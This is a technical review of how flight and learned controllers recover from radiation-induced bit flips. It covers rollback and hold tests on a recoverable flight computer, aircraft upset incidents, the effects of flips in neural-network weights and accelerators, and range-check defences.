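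Honeywell based the Recoverable Computer System (RCS) on the computer that handles displays, flight management and similar tasks on the Boeing 777, and delivered the prototype to NASA in 1997. *Testing a Flight Control System for Neutron-Induced Disturbances* (Belcastro, Eure and Hess, 2006) describes how it works. Two processors calculate the same commands for the ailerons, which roll the aircraft, and the elevators, which pitch it. Hardware compares the two results bit by bit at every clock cycle, and the computer discards both if they differ.

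A wrong result from one processor never reaches the actuators because the comparison catches it first. This avoids the late detection that can make holding the last output ineffective. The comparison would miss an identical error in both processors, but independent particles are very unlikely to cause one.

The computer also keeps copies of its important variables from several past frames (its 50-millisecond samples) in a protected part of its memory. After a mismatch it performs a rollback, loading a saved copy into both processors and continuing from there.

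The actuators receive a constant command during recovery. Zhang, Gray and González, in *Performance Analysis of Recoverable Flight Control Systems Using Hybrid Dynamical Models*, state that the outputs stay frozen until the saved values are available. Zhang (2006), in *Performance Analysis of Recoverable Flight Control Systems Subject to Neutron-Induced Upsets*, shows a recorded example. The upset signal came at frame 13,865. Both commands stayed the same from frame 13,867 to frame 13,873, a span of six intervals, or 0.3 seconds. At frame 13,874, the computer loaded the older values and resumed its calculation. About 80% of recoveries lasted six frames, and the rest lasted five.

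The RCS thus holds its output while it repairs its state. Tests of this computer show how holding and repair work together, but provide little evidence about what a hold would do without the repair.

### Rollback, reset and cold restart

Rollback, reset and cold restart are three common ways to restart a controller after an error. They differ mainly in the state from which the controller resumes. A reset sets the controller's variables to fixed starting values. A cold restart, or reboot, reloads the operating system and starts the control program again, which takes longer. The table compares the three methods on the throttle controller, assuming the engine needed a steady x of 40 degrees before the upset and the program's starting value is 0.

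| Method | State after recovery | x in the throttle controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rollback | A saved copy from a few samples earlier | 40 |
| Reset | Fixed starting values | 0 |
| Cold restart | Fixed starting values, unless a saved copy survives | 0, or 40 from a saved copy |

If x restarts at 0, the integrator needs at least half a second to climb back to 40, even at its largest valid input of 76 degrees per second. The throttle would drop when the controller recovered, no matter how well the output policy had handled the outage. The anti-windup formula described earlier could avoid this drop.

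A rollback has a smaller version of the same problem when the plant is moving. If x was rising by 0.6 degrees per sample and the recovery took six samples, the restored value would be at least 3.6 degrees too low.

A cold restart can preserve the controller's state. *Reset-Driven Fault Tolerance* proposes resetting the computer in every control cycle, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A protected area of ordinary memory carries the state from one cycle to the next, and a watchdog timer forces a reset if the program crashes. The resets clear undetected errors from the code and working data, but not errors that the program has already saved as part of the state.

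*Stability of digital control systems implemented in error-recoverable computers* (2008) compares the three methods on a model of an F-16's pitching motion. It rates each method by its minimum average interarrival spacing, the shortest average time between faults at which the control loop stays stable. A smaller minimum is better. This measure suits repeated faults, such as those in a long electrical storm, better than a single upset.

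### A model of an aircraft with frozen controls

Zhang modelled the Boeing 737 and its computer as a system that switches between two kinds of motion. In normal operation the computer corrects the aircraft's path in every frame, and during a recovery the ailerons and elevators receive constant commands. The model has the form

x(k+1) = A_θ·x(k) + G_θ·w(k)

y(k) = C_θ·x(k)

Here x is a list of eight numbers that describe the motion of the aircraft and its controller, w is random wind, and y contains the altitude, airspeed and direction of travel. The label θ shows whether the computer is working normally or recovering, which determines the set of matrices used in frame k.

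A finite-state machine determines θ. It has a normal state N and six recovery states, R1 to R6. In N, an upset arrives in each frame with probability p and moves the machine to R1. The machine then advances one state per frame. From R5 it returns to N with probability 20% and goes on to R6 with probability 80%, which reproduces the measured recovery times. An upset during a recovery has no effect, as in the real computer.

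Zhang asks first whether the loop is stable in the mean-square sense, meaning that without wind the average of the squared deviation dies out. A plant with a single state variable shows what this involves. Let s be the factor by which its squared deviation changes in a normal frame and g the factor in a frozen frame. With recoveries of six frames, the loop is stable if

(1−p)·s + p·s·g⁶ < 1

Suppose the deviation shrinks by 1% in a normal frame and grows by 20% in a frozen one, so that it triples during a recovery. Then s is 0.98, g is 1.44, and p must stay below 0.0026, or one upset every 390 frames on average. If upsets came exactly 390 frames apart, the deviation would shrink about fiftyfold between recoveries and then triple, so it would shrink overall. The average squared deviation grows anyway because random upsets sometimes come close together, and squaring gives the rare flights where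 this happens a large weight.

For the aircraft, Zhang replaced s and g with matrices and checked the largest eigenvalue of a combined matrix with 896 rows. *Performance Analysis and Validation of a Recoverable Flight Control System* (Zhang, Gray and González, 2005) reports a limit of 0.0016 upsets per frame, or one every 31 seconds. An earlier version, in which every recovery lasted six frames, gave 0.0015.

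The model has two weaknesses as evidence about output policies. It includes the freeze but leaves out the rollback, because tracking the saved copies would have made the matrices too large for reliable calculation. The model would therefore give the same result whether the controller resumed from the right state or a wrong one. Zhang also fitted the normal and frozen motion separately, with eight state variables for the normal motion and six for the frozen motion, and added two artificial variables to the frozen fit so that the two could be joined. The same eight values may therefore not describe exactly the same motion in both fits, which makes the stability limit uncertain.

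### One-hour flights with simulated upsets

To test the model, the researchers connected the real RCS to a simulated 737 at NASA's Langley Research Center. The aircraft flew level at 34,000 feet in a light wind of one foot per second. Software triggered recoveries at random, at one of six rates, and the researchers ran ten one-hour flights of 72,000 frames at each rate. They measured tracking error as the mean squared difference between the aircraft's altitude and its altitude in a flight with the same wind and no upsets.

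They ran this set of 60 flights twice. In the first series, an upset could never directly follow another, and in the second, every frame had the same chance of an upset. The table gives the measured tracking error divided by the model's prediction, so 1 means perfect agreement. (Zhang's printed definition of the error would turn these ratios upside down, but the scatter of the measurements fits only this reading.)

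| Upsets per frame | Upsets per hour | First series, all flights | First series, outliers removed | Second series, all flights | Second series, outliers removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 7 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.0004 | 29 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.0006 | 43 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.0009 | 65 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.0012 | 86 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

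Zhang concludes that the model describes the aircraft faithfully and calls the errors small compared with the cruising altitude of 34,000 feet. That comparison means little because the errors are ratios, not distances. The agreement is fair at the higher rates and poor at the lowest, which is closest to real flying. Part of the disagreement may come from the test equipment. The computer and the simulator were not synchronized, so two flights with the same wind and upsets still differed by about 8% of their altitude deviations, and this difference counts as tracking error even though no upset caused it.

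Zhang also discarded 7 of the 50 flights with upsets in the first series and 12 of the 50 in the second because their errors lay far from the others. Removing outliers matters more here than in most experiments, since a designer choosing an output policy would want to examine the flights with the largest errors first, as with the rare 16-command burst in the pendulum study.

The errors were modest. At 0.0012 upsets per frame, the computer spent about 25 seconds of each hour with frozen controls, and the model predicts a typical altitude error of about six feet. The researchers did not test rates near the predicted stability limit. Zhang shows an unstable flight at an upset probability of 0.26, at which the controls are frozen more than half the time.

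Software triggered these recoveries, so no data were corrupted. The flights measured the effect of the freeze and the rollback when both work as intended. They also took place in calm cruise, where the right command changes slowly, which favours a hold.

### In the neutron beam

In February 2004 the researchers took the same computer and simulator to the Los Alamos Neutron Science Center, which can produce neutrons with energies much like those in the atmosphere. Eure, Belcastro and colleagues report in *Closed-Loop Neutron Particle Effects Testing on a Recoverable Flight Control Computer* that the beam was about 260,000 times as intense as natural neutron radiation at 34,000 feet. They ran about 100 simulated flights with the beam on and about 100 with it off. The beam was only one to three inches wide, so they aimed it at eleven parts of the computer in turn.

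Nothing went wrong in any flight without the beam. With it, Belcastro and colleagues' counts for the eleven positions total 300 recoveries in 54 hours. Eure and colleagues closely examined one recovery in which the commands stayed constant for seven frames. They saw no noticeable change in the aircraft's motion in that recovery or in any other they had examined by then. This is the best direct evidence that an airliner in calm cruise can tolerate a hold of about 0.3 seconds after a real upset.

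The computer also rebooted 15 times, and 31 flights ended early because it lost communication or synchronisation with the simulator. In one flight that Eure and colleagues describe, it recovered 31 times and then stopped. The aircraft had stayed at 34,000 feet until then, but went out of control. Whenever the computer stopped, they had to switch its power off and on again.

Belcastro and colleagues set aside the failed flights, which they attribute to "strike counters" left over from the 777 software. These counters reboot or stop the computer after too many recovery attempts within a set time. Their limits were meant for natural radiation, so a beam this strong would trip them far too often. That explanation fits the busiest beam position, which had 145 recoveries and 16 failed flights. It fits less well where the beam hit a chip next to the processor. There the computer lost communication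 once with no recorded recoveries, so a strike counter could be responsible only if it also counted failed recovery attempts.

A stopped computer cannot carry out any output policy. An airliner has several computers doing the same work, so another could take over, but this test had only one.

Belcastro and colleagues use the measured rates to calculate how often the computer would recover in normal flight. The highest rate for any beam position is 0.000027 recoveries per flight hour, or one in about 37,000 hours. Assuming 3,000 flight hours a year, as they do, one aircraft would have one recovery every 12 years and a fleet of 1,000 would have one every four or five days. The predicted stability limit is about four million times higher than this rate, so the mean-square stability test has no practical bearing on upsets at cruise altitude.

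Zhang used eleven of the beam flights to estimate the effect on altitude. The average upset rate was 0.0002 per frame, and the average squared altitude error was 6.7 square feet, or 4.1 without one outlying flight. Scaled to natural radiation levels, the typical error is below 0.01 feet, but this figure averages a few disturbed minutes over thousands of undisturbed hours. If each upset contributes equally, 4.1 square feet at 0.0002 upsets per frame corresponds to an error of about four feet lasting a minute after each upset. Passengers would not notice a four-foot error, but it is a better basis than the long-run average for comparing output policies.

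### Switching the recovery off

The researchers also flew the simulator with the rollback disabled, so that the older 777 software handled a mismatch by resetting the commands instead of restoring earlier ones. Eure and colleagues examined one such flight in the neutron beam and again saw no noticeable disturbance. They explain that the simulated air was still, so the commands were very small and the reset changed them very little. They add that one flight is too few to judge how robust the older method is.

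That flight is the closest these tests come to comparing a held command with a fixed replacement value. It shows why calm cruise is a poor condition for the comparison. If the right command is already close to the fixed value, every policy gives nearly the same result.

In *Evaluation of Honeywell Recoverable Computer System (RCS) in Presence of Electromagnetic Effects*, Malekpour tested the same computer on a more demanding task, automatic landing, inside a chamber filled with strong radio waves. With recovery switched on, the computer completed 175 simulated flights, and Malekpour called it resilient. With recovery off, it had two upsets in 165 flights. In the flight that Malekpour shows, an upset caused a spike in the elevator command and the simulated aircraft crashed.

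The crash shows how much a brief wrong command can matter near the ground, but the difference between the two groups of flights is weak evidence for the recovery method. If the upsets were unrelated to the recovery setting, there would still be about a one in four chance that both happened in the group without recovery. Malekpour could not reproduce either upset and does not say whether the spike was a reset value or a corrupted one.

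### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 with 315 people on board, pitched down twice without pilot command while cruising off Western Australia. The movements injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its final report, AO-2008-070, in 2011.

Three units measure the aircraft's speed, attitude and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and send the values to the flight-control computers. The trouble began when one unit started sending spikes, which are brief, very large false values, in its angle of attack. The computers normally used the average of the first two units' values and compared each unit with the median of all three. If the first or second unit differed too much from the median, the computers held the last good average for 1.2 seconds instead of using the live one.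 If a unit stayed wrong for more than a second, the computers excluded it for the rest of the flight.

The computers went back to the live average after 1.2 seconds because, by then, a brief fault would have passed and a lasting one would have led to the unit's exclusion. This reasoning was sensible, but the design did not allow for a second spike just as the hold ended.

| Time after the first spike | Value from the faulty unit | Value that the computers used |
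| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 seconds | Spike | Last good average |
| Between the spikes | Normal | Last good average |
| 1.2 seconds | Second spike | Live average, including the spike |

Neither spike lasted long enough for the computers to exclude the unit. The false average indicated that the wing was close to stalling, so the computers moved the elevators to push the nose down. The Bureau found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus then redesigned the method.

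The accident suggests that a hold should end only when a new value passes the check. The A330's rule instead ended the hold after a fixed time. Under the output rule described earlier, every new value must pass the check, even during a hold, so a second spike would have started another hold.

Two things limit what the accident can show about bit flips. The computers held an input, the angle of attack, and kept calculating new elevator commands throughout. The Bureau also never established what triggered the fault. It concluded that the faulty unit had probably labelled the value of one quantity as another, for instance by sending altitude data as angle of attack. It found that this type of unit was susceptible to particle strikes but did not have enough evidence to say that one had occurred.

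### The A320 pitch-down of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command from the pilots and lost about 100 feet, injuring 22 people. The autopilot stayed on, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The incident led Airbus to warn about solar radiation.

Attention soon turned to the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), of which the A320 has two. The official accounts agree that the ELAC was probably involved but differ in emphasis.

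| Organisation | Account of the event |
| --- | --- |
| Airbus, the manufacturer | Intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the flight controls |
| BEA, the French investigation bureau | The event probably happened during a switch from one ELAC to the other |
| EASA, the European regulator | A malfunction of the ELAC was a possible contributing factor |

On 28 November, EASA issued an emergency directive requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected ELACs before the next flight, except for a few flights without passengers to reach a maintenance base. EASA warned that, in the worst case, an elevator movement could exceed the aircraft's structural limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration issued a matching directive. The recall covered some 6,000 aircraft, and the remedy for most was to return to an earlier version of the ELAC software.

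The older software ran in the same radiation, so if Airbus's explanation is right, the two versions must differ in how well they cope with corrupted data. The public statements do not describe the difference.

Airbus's announcement and the emergency directives do not specify what the ELAC sent to the elevators just before the drop. It may have sent a wrong command, held an old one or sent nothing until the other computer took over. The event is therefore not evidence for or against zeroing or holding.

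Any fail-silent design with a backup needs the backup to take over quickly enough and from a correct state. The BEA's account raises the question of whether the second ELAC did so.

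## What bit flips do to a learned controller

Engineers wrote the flight-control computers' programs rule by rule, but in a learned controller, training sets the numbers that turn measurements into commands. Most learned controllers are neural networks, which are made of layers. The first layer multiplies the measurements by stored constants called weights and adds up the products to make a new list of numbers. Each later layer does the same with the list from the layer before it, and the last layer produces the command. Between layers, the network applies a simple rule to each number, such as replacing negative values with zero. Without this rule, the layers could be combined into one.

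Suppose a network controls the throttle. Its last layer receives two intermediate values, 0.8 and 0.2, and has the weights 0.75 and −0.5. The sum is

0.75 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

which stands for half of the throttle's 70-degree range, or 35 degrees. Real networks have thousands to billions of weights, but the arithmetic is the same.

### How long the error lasts

Like a flipped gain Kₚ, a flipped weight stays wrong until something reloads it, but its effect varies because the network multiplies the weight by a different number in each sample. The flip has no effect while that number is zero, so a corrupted weight may not affect the output until an unusual measurement makes the number nonzero.

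A flip in an intermediate value usually spoils only one command, but the error can be large. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) found that the most vulnerable components are those that can hold a much wider range of values than their data need. Its example is the accumulator, which holds a running sum of products. A sum of 100 products of 8-bit numbers is at most about 1.6 million, but one flip in a 32-bit accumulator can change the sum by a billion.

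A recurrent network also has a memory. At each sample, it combines the new measurements with its hidden state, a list of numbers kept from the previous sample (*DeepCover*, 2024). A bit flip in the hidden state carries forward to later samples, like a flip in the integrator x. How quickly the error fades depends on the training. If the network keeps 90% of a hidden value from one sample to the next, the error falls to a tenth after 22 samples. A network trained to retain its hidden state for longer also retains the error for longer.

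The last place a bit can flip is the control logic of the accelerator, a chip or circuit built to do these multiplications quickly. The control logic decides which numbers to fetch, when to multiply and where to put the results. An upset there can stop the calculation, or let it finish on time with wrong results. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) describes a simulation that injected 100,000 upsets into the unprotected control logic of an accelerator for satellites. Most of the faults that had a visible effect produced incorrect results, not hangs. Watchdogs detect a stalled program but may miss a wrong output, as *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) points out.

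### One weight and eight flips

The damage from a bit flip in a weight depends on the number format and the bit's position. In the 32-bit floating-point format, a weight of 0.75 is stored as 1.5 × 2⁻¹. The chip stores the exponent with 127 added, so −1 becomes 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the leading 0 to 1 gives 254, which represents an exponent of 127, so the weight becomes 1.5 × 2¹²⁷.

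Many controllers save memory by storing weights as 8-bit integers from −128 to 127, with one scale for each row of weights. With a scale of 0.01, the chip stores 0.75 as 75, or 01001011. The top bit counts as −128, so flipping it changes the stored integer to −53 and the weight to −0.53.

The table shows the effect of such flips on the 0.75 in the throttle example. As before, the controller limits the command to between 0 and 70 degrees.

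| Format | Flipped bit | Weight (correct: 0.75) | Throttle command (correct: 35°) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit floating point | Highest exponent bit | 2.6 × 10³⁸ | 70° |
| 32-bit floating point | Lowest exponent bit | 1.5 | 70° |
| 32-bit floating point | Sign | −0.75 | 0° |
| 32-bit floating point | Highest fraction bit | 0.5 | 21° |
| 32-bit floating point | Lowest fraction bit | 0.75000006 | 35.000003° |
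| 8-bit integer | Top bit (sign) | −0.53 | 0° |
| 8-bit integer | Next bit | 0.11 | 0° |
| 8-bit integer | Lowest bit | 0.74 | 34.4° |

How much a bit flip changes a number depends on which bit flips. If the exponent bits are numbered from 0, flipping bit j multiplies or divides the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ, according to *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026). That factor is 2 for the lowest exponent bit, 65,536 for the fifth and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for the eighth. Flipping a fraction bit changes the number by at most half its size.

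The highest exponent bit is 1 in numbers with a magnitude of 2 or more and 0 in smaller ones. Flipping it made the throttle controller's x of 40 practically zero, but it makes a weight of 0.75 enormous. *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) notes that most trained weights lie between −1 and 1, so nearly all of them are vulnerable to this flip. *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) flipped sign and exponent bits in image-recognition networks and counted the flips that lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. In two small networks, the highest exponent bit accounted for 91–93% of them.

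The dangerous bit is only one of the 32 in a 32-bit weight, so about 3% of random flips hit it. *RangeGuard* (2026) describes bfloat16 as a shorter format with the same eight exponent bits but only seven fraction bits, which makes the share one in 16. Storing weights in bfloat16 halves the number of bits that particles can hit but leaves the same number of dangerous ones.

The integer format limits the damage, because one flip can change a weight by at most 128 steps of its scale, which is about the size of the largest weight in its row. The two-weight example exaggerates the effect on the command, because one weight in a large layer is a small part of the sum. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured the effect of flips on a network that controls a robot arm. With 8-bit weights, 300 random flips moved the command by about 0.004, against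 a typical command size of 0.8. With bfloat16 weights, flipping the highest exponent bit of one deliberately chosen weight moved the command by 0.306.

### No illegal states

A finite-state machine can use a code in which any single flip produces an illegal pattern, so a simple circuit can detect the error. In a network, however, every pattern of an 8-bit weight is a legal number, and a fault-free network might command any throttle angle in the table at some other moment. A check on the sum before the cut-off would reject 10³⁸ but could hardly reject −0.5, because fault-free controllers also produce sums outside the actuator's range.

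Running the network twice and comparing the results exposes a flip in an intermediate value, but if a weight is wrong, both runs use it and give the same wrong command. A checksum can catch the wrong weight, just as it can catch an error in any other constant.

Floating-point formats have two kinds of special value, infinity and NaN, and programs often test for them. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how many errors such a test would catch in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*. They simulated a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) gate by gate, forced one gate output at a time to stay at 0 or 1, and examined about 600 million wrong numbers that caused no alarm.

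| Type of wrong number | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Zero | 50.7% |
| Ordinary but wrong value | 48.3% |
| Infinity or NaN | 1.0% |

These were permanent faults, like those from wear or manufacturing defects, so the shares may differ for particle strikes. The large share of zeros came mainly from faults in the control logic that kept the processor from writing its results, so the output memory still contained its initial zeros. In a controller that reuses the same output memory in every sample, such a fault would probably leave the previous command in place. Either way, the actuator would receive a zero or a held value that the designer had not chosen, and no fault signal would start an age counter.

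### Drones, cars and robot arms in closed loop

A network's wrong command matters only through its effect on the plant, so the most useful simulations connect the faulty network to a vehicle or robot. In an early example, *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) first simulated a robot that had to cross a grid of squares without entering a trap. Some versions used a neural network and others a learned table with a value for each move from each square. Flips that affected a single step barely changed how often the robot reached its goal, because it could correct one wrong move with the next. Flips in memory, which affected every step, did far more harm.

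The other test used a simulated drone that flew indoors using a camera and a network that chose among 25 actions. The measure of performance was the average distance it flew before hitting something. The drone tolerated flips in the camera image best, since each image lasts one frame and neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Flips in intermediate values shortened the flights more, and flips in weights did the most damage, because an image-processing layer applies the same weight across the whole picture. The first two layers often discarded the error because they included a step that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. The last layer, which directly determines the action, was the most sensitive.

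Wan and colleagues also compared three 16-bit fixed-point formats. The format with four bits for the whole-number part tolerated more flips than those with seven or ten. Four bits were enough for the whole-number parts of the weights, so the extra range only allowed larger errors, as in the accumulator.

Many such studies flip a fixed share of all bits at once, which is a poor model of particle strikes. In *BERRY* (2023), a learned drone controller's success rate fell below 85% once more than 0.01% of its bits were wrong. For a network with a million 8-bit weights, that is 800 flips. At the solar-storm rate of 60 errors per hour per gigabyte, an unprotected network of that size would average one flip every 17 hours. BERRY concerns chips that run at low voltage to save energy, where that many errors are realistic.

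*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the driver-assistance program OpenPilot in a driving simulator. OpenPilot's network estimates the lane, the distance to the car ahead and the path to follow. In each one-minute run, the car started at 35 miles per hour, 50 metres behind another car, and approached it in one of four traffic situations. Each fault flipped two bits in the network's weights, and the bits stayed flipped for the rest of the run. The researchers either picked the bits at random or searched for the pair that would push the planned path furthest off course. They also compared flipping the bits at a random time with flipping them at a dangerous moment, such as when the gap to the car ahead was already short.

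| Fault | Followed too closely | Left the lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random bits, random time | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Searched bits, random time | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Searched bits, dangerous moment | 42% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

The car drove almost as well with random sign-bit flips as with no fault. Because these flips never hit the highest exponent bit, the result probably understates the risk from a random particle strike. The flips found by search were mostly in sign and exponent bits.

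In the runs where bits chosen by search were flipped at a dangerous moment, the first hazard came 3.6 seconds after the fault on average. If OpenPilot sent one command in every 10-millisecond step of the simulation, it would have sent about 360 in that time. Zhao and colleagues add that the faults could delay or suppress the system's own hazard warnings. A monitor that relies on a corrupted network's estimates is therefore a weak safeguard.

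The results apply to memory without error correction. The usual error-correcting code repairs one flipped bit per word of memory, so it would repair two flips in different words. It reports two flips in the same word but can't repair them.

Gao and colleagues studied larger networks, with three to seven billion weights, that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. One network succeeded in 88% of 50 simulated attempts at a set of tasks. With 300 random flips in its 8-bit weights, it succeeded in 80%, a difference that could be chance. With three flips chosen by a search, it failed every time. Networks of another type, which start from random numbers and refine them into a movement over ten steps, failed only after 100 to 300 chosen flips.

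Gao and colleagues simulated the effect of 100 bit flips on a real arm controlled by a network of this second type. The arm completed 14 of 20 attempts without flips, 16 of 20 with random flips and none of 20 with chosen flips.

The random flips are the relevant comparison for radiation. If 300 of them caused no failure, fewer than about one in 100 is fatal. That is reassuring for a single flip, but less so for a large memory that collects flips over a long time. Seven billion 8-bit weights take up about seven gigabytes and, without error correction, would collect 300 flips in about 43 minutes at the solar-storm rate for aircraft. A robot on the ground gets much less radiation, but the flips still add up until something reloads the weights.

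*CREATE* (2026) also injects errors into a robot's networks, testing the one that plans separately from the one that controls its movements. Deliberate faults can be worse than chance ones because the attacker chooses what to hit. In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) timed disturbances of a chip's power supply and clock to hit particular operations in controllers that learn the value of each action. In a simulated traffic-light controller, injecting a single infinite value increased the vehicles' total waiting time 148-fold.

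### Neutrons on graphics processors

An injection program flips only the bits that its author selects, whereas a particle beam also reaches the logic between them. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) reports on two types of GPU exposed to neutron beams for the equivalent of more than 380,000 years at ground level. The GPUs ran networks that recognise objects in pictures, and each error either crashed the program or silently changed the output.

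Crashes were more common than silent errors in every configuration. A crash is the better failure for a controller, because a watchdog can detect it and trigger the output policy. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues counted a silent error as critical if it changed which objects the network reported.

On the older GPU, error correction reduced silent errors by only 14–22%. It mainly removed harmless ones, so the share that were critical rose from 8% to 61% for one network and from 5% to 25% for another. These figures would mean that error correction made critical errors several times as common, which is hard to explain, so the exact shares deserve caution. Even so, error correction clearly has a basic limit, because it protects stored numbers but not the circuits that schedule and carry out the calculations.

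GPUs run calculations in groups of 32, and one particle striking those circuits can corrupt the whole group. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues then used software to inject several kinds of fault into one network. A realistic mixture of faults matched the critical error rate measured in the beam, but single-bit flips alone gave a rate 8.7 times too low with 32-bit numbers and 3.5 times too low with 16-bit numbers. Simulations that flip only stored weights, like those with the car and the robot arm, leave out these larger errors.

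*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) tested a spiking network, whose units accumulate input and send pulses, in a neutron beam. The circuit ran on an FPGA with flash configuration memory, which neutrons do not upset, so any errors came from the network's own weights and unit states. The results suggest that a network that keeps learning while it runs may not need to store its weights in triplicate.

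### Thirty-nine wrong answers on time

In September 2026, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues reported a test that shows how a silent failure appears from outside, in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*. They ran Tensil, an open-source accelerator, on a small Linux computer in a proton beam, with no added protection. Its network classified ten pictures in blocks of 100 answers, giving one answer every 23 to 24 milliseconds. After each block, the program reloaded the accelerator's circuit and the network's weights.

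In one block, the first 61 answers were right and the next 39 were all "bird", although none of the ten pictures showed a bird. The program kept running, the answers arrived on time, and neither the system log nor the power readings showed anything unusual. A memory test before the block had passed. The wrong answers continued until the scheduled reload, so nobody knows how long they would have lasted without it.

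Memon and colleagues could not locate the fault. It may have been a corrupted constant in the last layer, which adds a constant to each category's score regardless of the picture. If a bit flip made the constant for "bird" very large, "bird" would always get the highest score. Reloading the weights would repair that, but the next block failed to run, which suggests that the fault may have been in a part of the computer that the reload did not reach.

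A throttle network with the same fault would send one fixed angle regardless of the engine's speed. The 39 answers took about 0.9 seconds, in which the throttle controller would take about 60 samples. The fault would affect the engine like a long hold, but at an angle that was never correct.

The beam also stopped the program seven times. Two of these failures needed only a program restart, four needed a reboot or board reset, and one needed the beam turned off and the power cycled. Anyone watching whether answers arrived could at least have noticed these failures.

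The experimenters found the silent errors only because they knew the right answer for every picture. They recorded two such events, with 42 wrong answers among the 6,200 they could check. Both events occurred at the two higher beam energies, where answer records survived for only 20 of 49 blocks, so there may have been more silent errors.

The check also compared only the winning category, so it missed any error that changed the scores but not the winner. Such an error is harmless in an image classifier, but a controller's last layer outputs the command itself, so the error would reach the actuator. A small error might disappear in the plant's normal motion, as with the fail-bounded controllers. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* therefore advises tracing output errors to the robot's actions before applying results from image networks to control.

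## Zeroing, holding and fallback for learned controllers

An ordinary controller produces one command per sample, so the designer chooses only once between zero, hold and repair. A neural network computes thousands of intermediate values to produce its command, and the designer can make a similar choice for each of them. If the network replaces a bad value early enough, the command may still be usable.

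### Range checks inside the network

The usual method is range supervision, which has four steps:

1. Before the controller enters service, the designer runs the trained network on many ordinary inputs and records the smallest and largest value that each layer produces.
2. The designer adds a check after each layer and stores the recorded limits in it.
3. In service, the check compares every new value with the limits.
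4. If a value lies outside them, the check clips it to the nearest limit or sets it to zero.

In the throttle example, the last layer computes 0.75 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, or 35 degrees. Suppose the two intermediate values each have recorded limits of 0 and 1.2, and a flip in the highest exponent bit turns the 0.8 into 2.7 × 10³⁸. Without a check, the throttle opens fully. Clipping the corrupted value to 1.2 gives 56 degrees. Setting it to zero makes the sum negative, so the throttle closes. Clipping gets closer to 35 degrees here only because the layer has two inputs and the corrupted one was large before the flip.

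In a larger layer, most values are small. Suppose a layer adds up 100 values that average 0.1, so the correct sum is 10, and the recorded limit for each value is 2. If one value goes out of range, clipping gives 11.9 and zeroing gives 9.9. A flipped weight may push 20 values out of range at once, and then clipping gives 48 and zeroing gives 8.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared five treatments for out-of-range values on three image-recognition networks with 32-bit weights. They set the limits of the range check from 143,000 training images. A single random flip in a weight changed the answer for about 2% of the images, almost always because it hit the highest exponent bit, and the range check flagged about 99% or more of these errors. To compare the treatments, they flipped only sign and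 exponent bits. Ten such flips in the weights made at least half of the answers wrong in the unprotected networks.

| What replaces an out-of-range value | After flips in weights | After flips in intermediate values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The nearest limit | Weakest protection | Very good in two of the three networks |
| Zero | About 1% wrong answers or fewer | Under 0.5% wrong answers |
| A guess at the original value, based on the size of the error | As good as zero | As good as zero |
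| An average of the layer's healthy outputs | As good as zero | Weaker when there are many flips |
| A value rescaled into the normal range | Better than the nearest limit, worse than zero | Weakest protection |

Zeroing is simple, and no other method in the comparison beat it. On traffic-camera images, the most common dangerous mistake after a bit flip in a weight was labeling a pedestrian as a car, and zeroing prevented more than 99% of those cases.

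A NaN passes this kind of check. With ten flipped weights, 22% of runs in one network and 26% in another still ended in an infinity or a NaN after range supervision. Geissler and colleagues assumed that the system would then repeat the calculation or switch to a fallback, which is an output policy.

A flip that leaves the value inside its limits also goes unnoticed. For example, clearing the second-lowest exponent bit of the 0.8 gives 0.2, a normal value, so the throttle receives 3.5 degrees instead of 35.

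### Where a range check helps a controller

Image classifiers are a favourable test of clipping because, unlike controllers, they do not have to output a command of the right size. *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (Ma and Bloom, 2026) tested clipping on six networks with 8-bit integer weights that predict a number, such as the remaining life of a jet engine. Clipping both weights and intermediate values made no difference in four of the networks and reduced the extra error caused by bit flips by at most 6% in the other two. A flip cannot make an 8-bit weight enormous, so it rarely produces a value that a range check could detect.

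The running sums inside an accelerator are a better place for the check, because they have many more bits than they need. *CREATE* applies it there, in a chip design that multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the products in 24-bit accumulators. If a finished sum is too large for the layer's normal 8-bit output, the circuit sets it to zero. Suppose normal sums lie within ±20,000 and the correct sum is 3,000. A flip that adds about 4.2 million puts the sum far outside that range, and zeroing it leaves an error of only 3,000. A flip that adds 8,192 gives 11,192, which passes the check because it is within the normal range.

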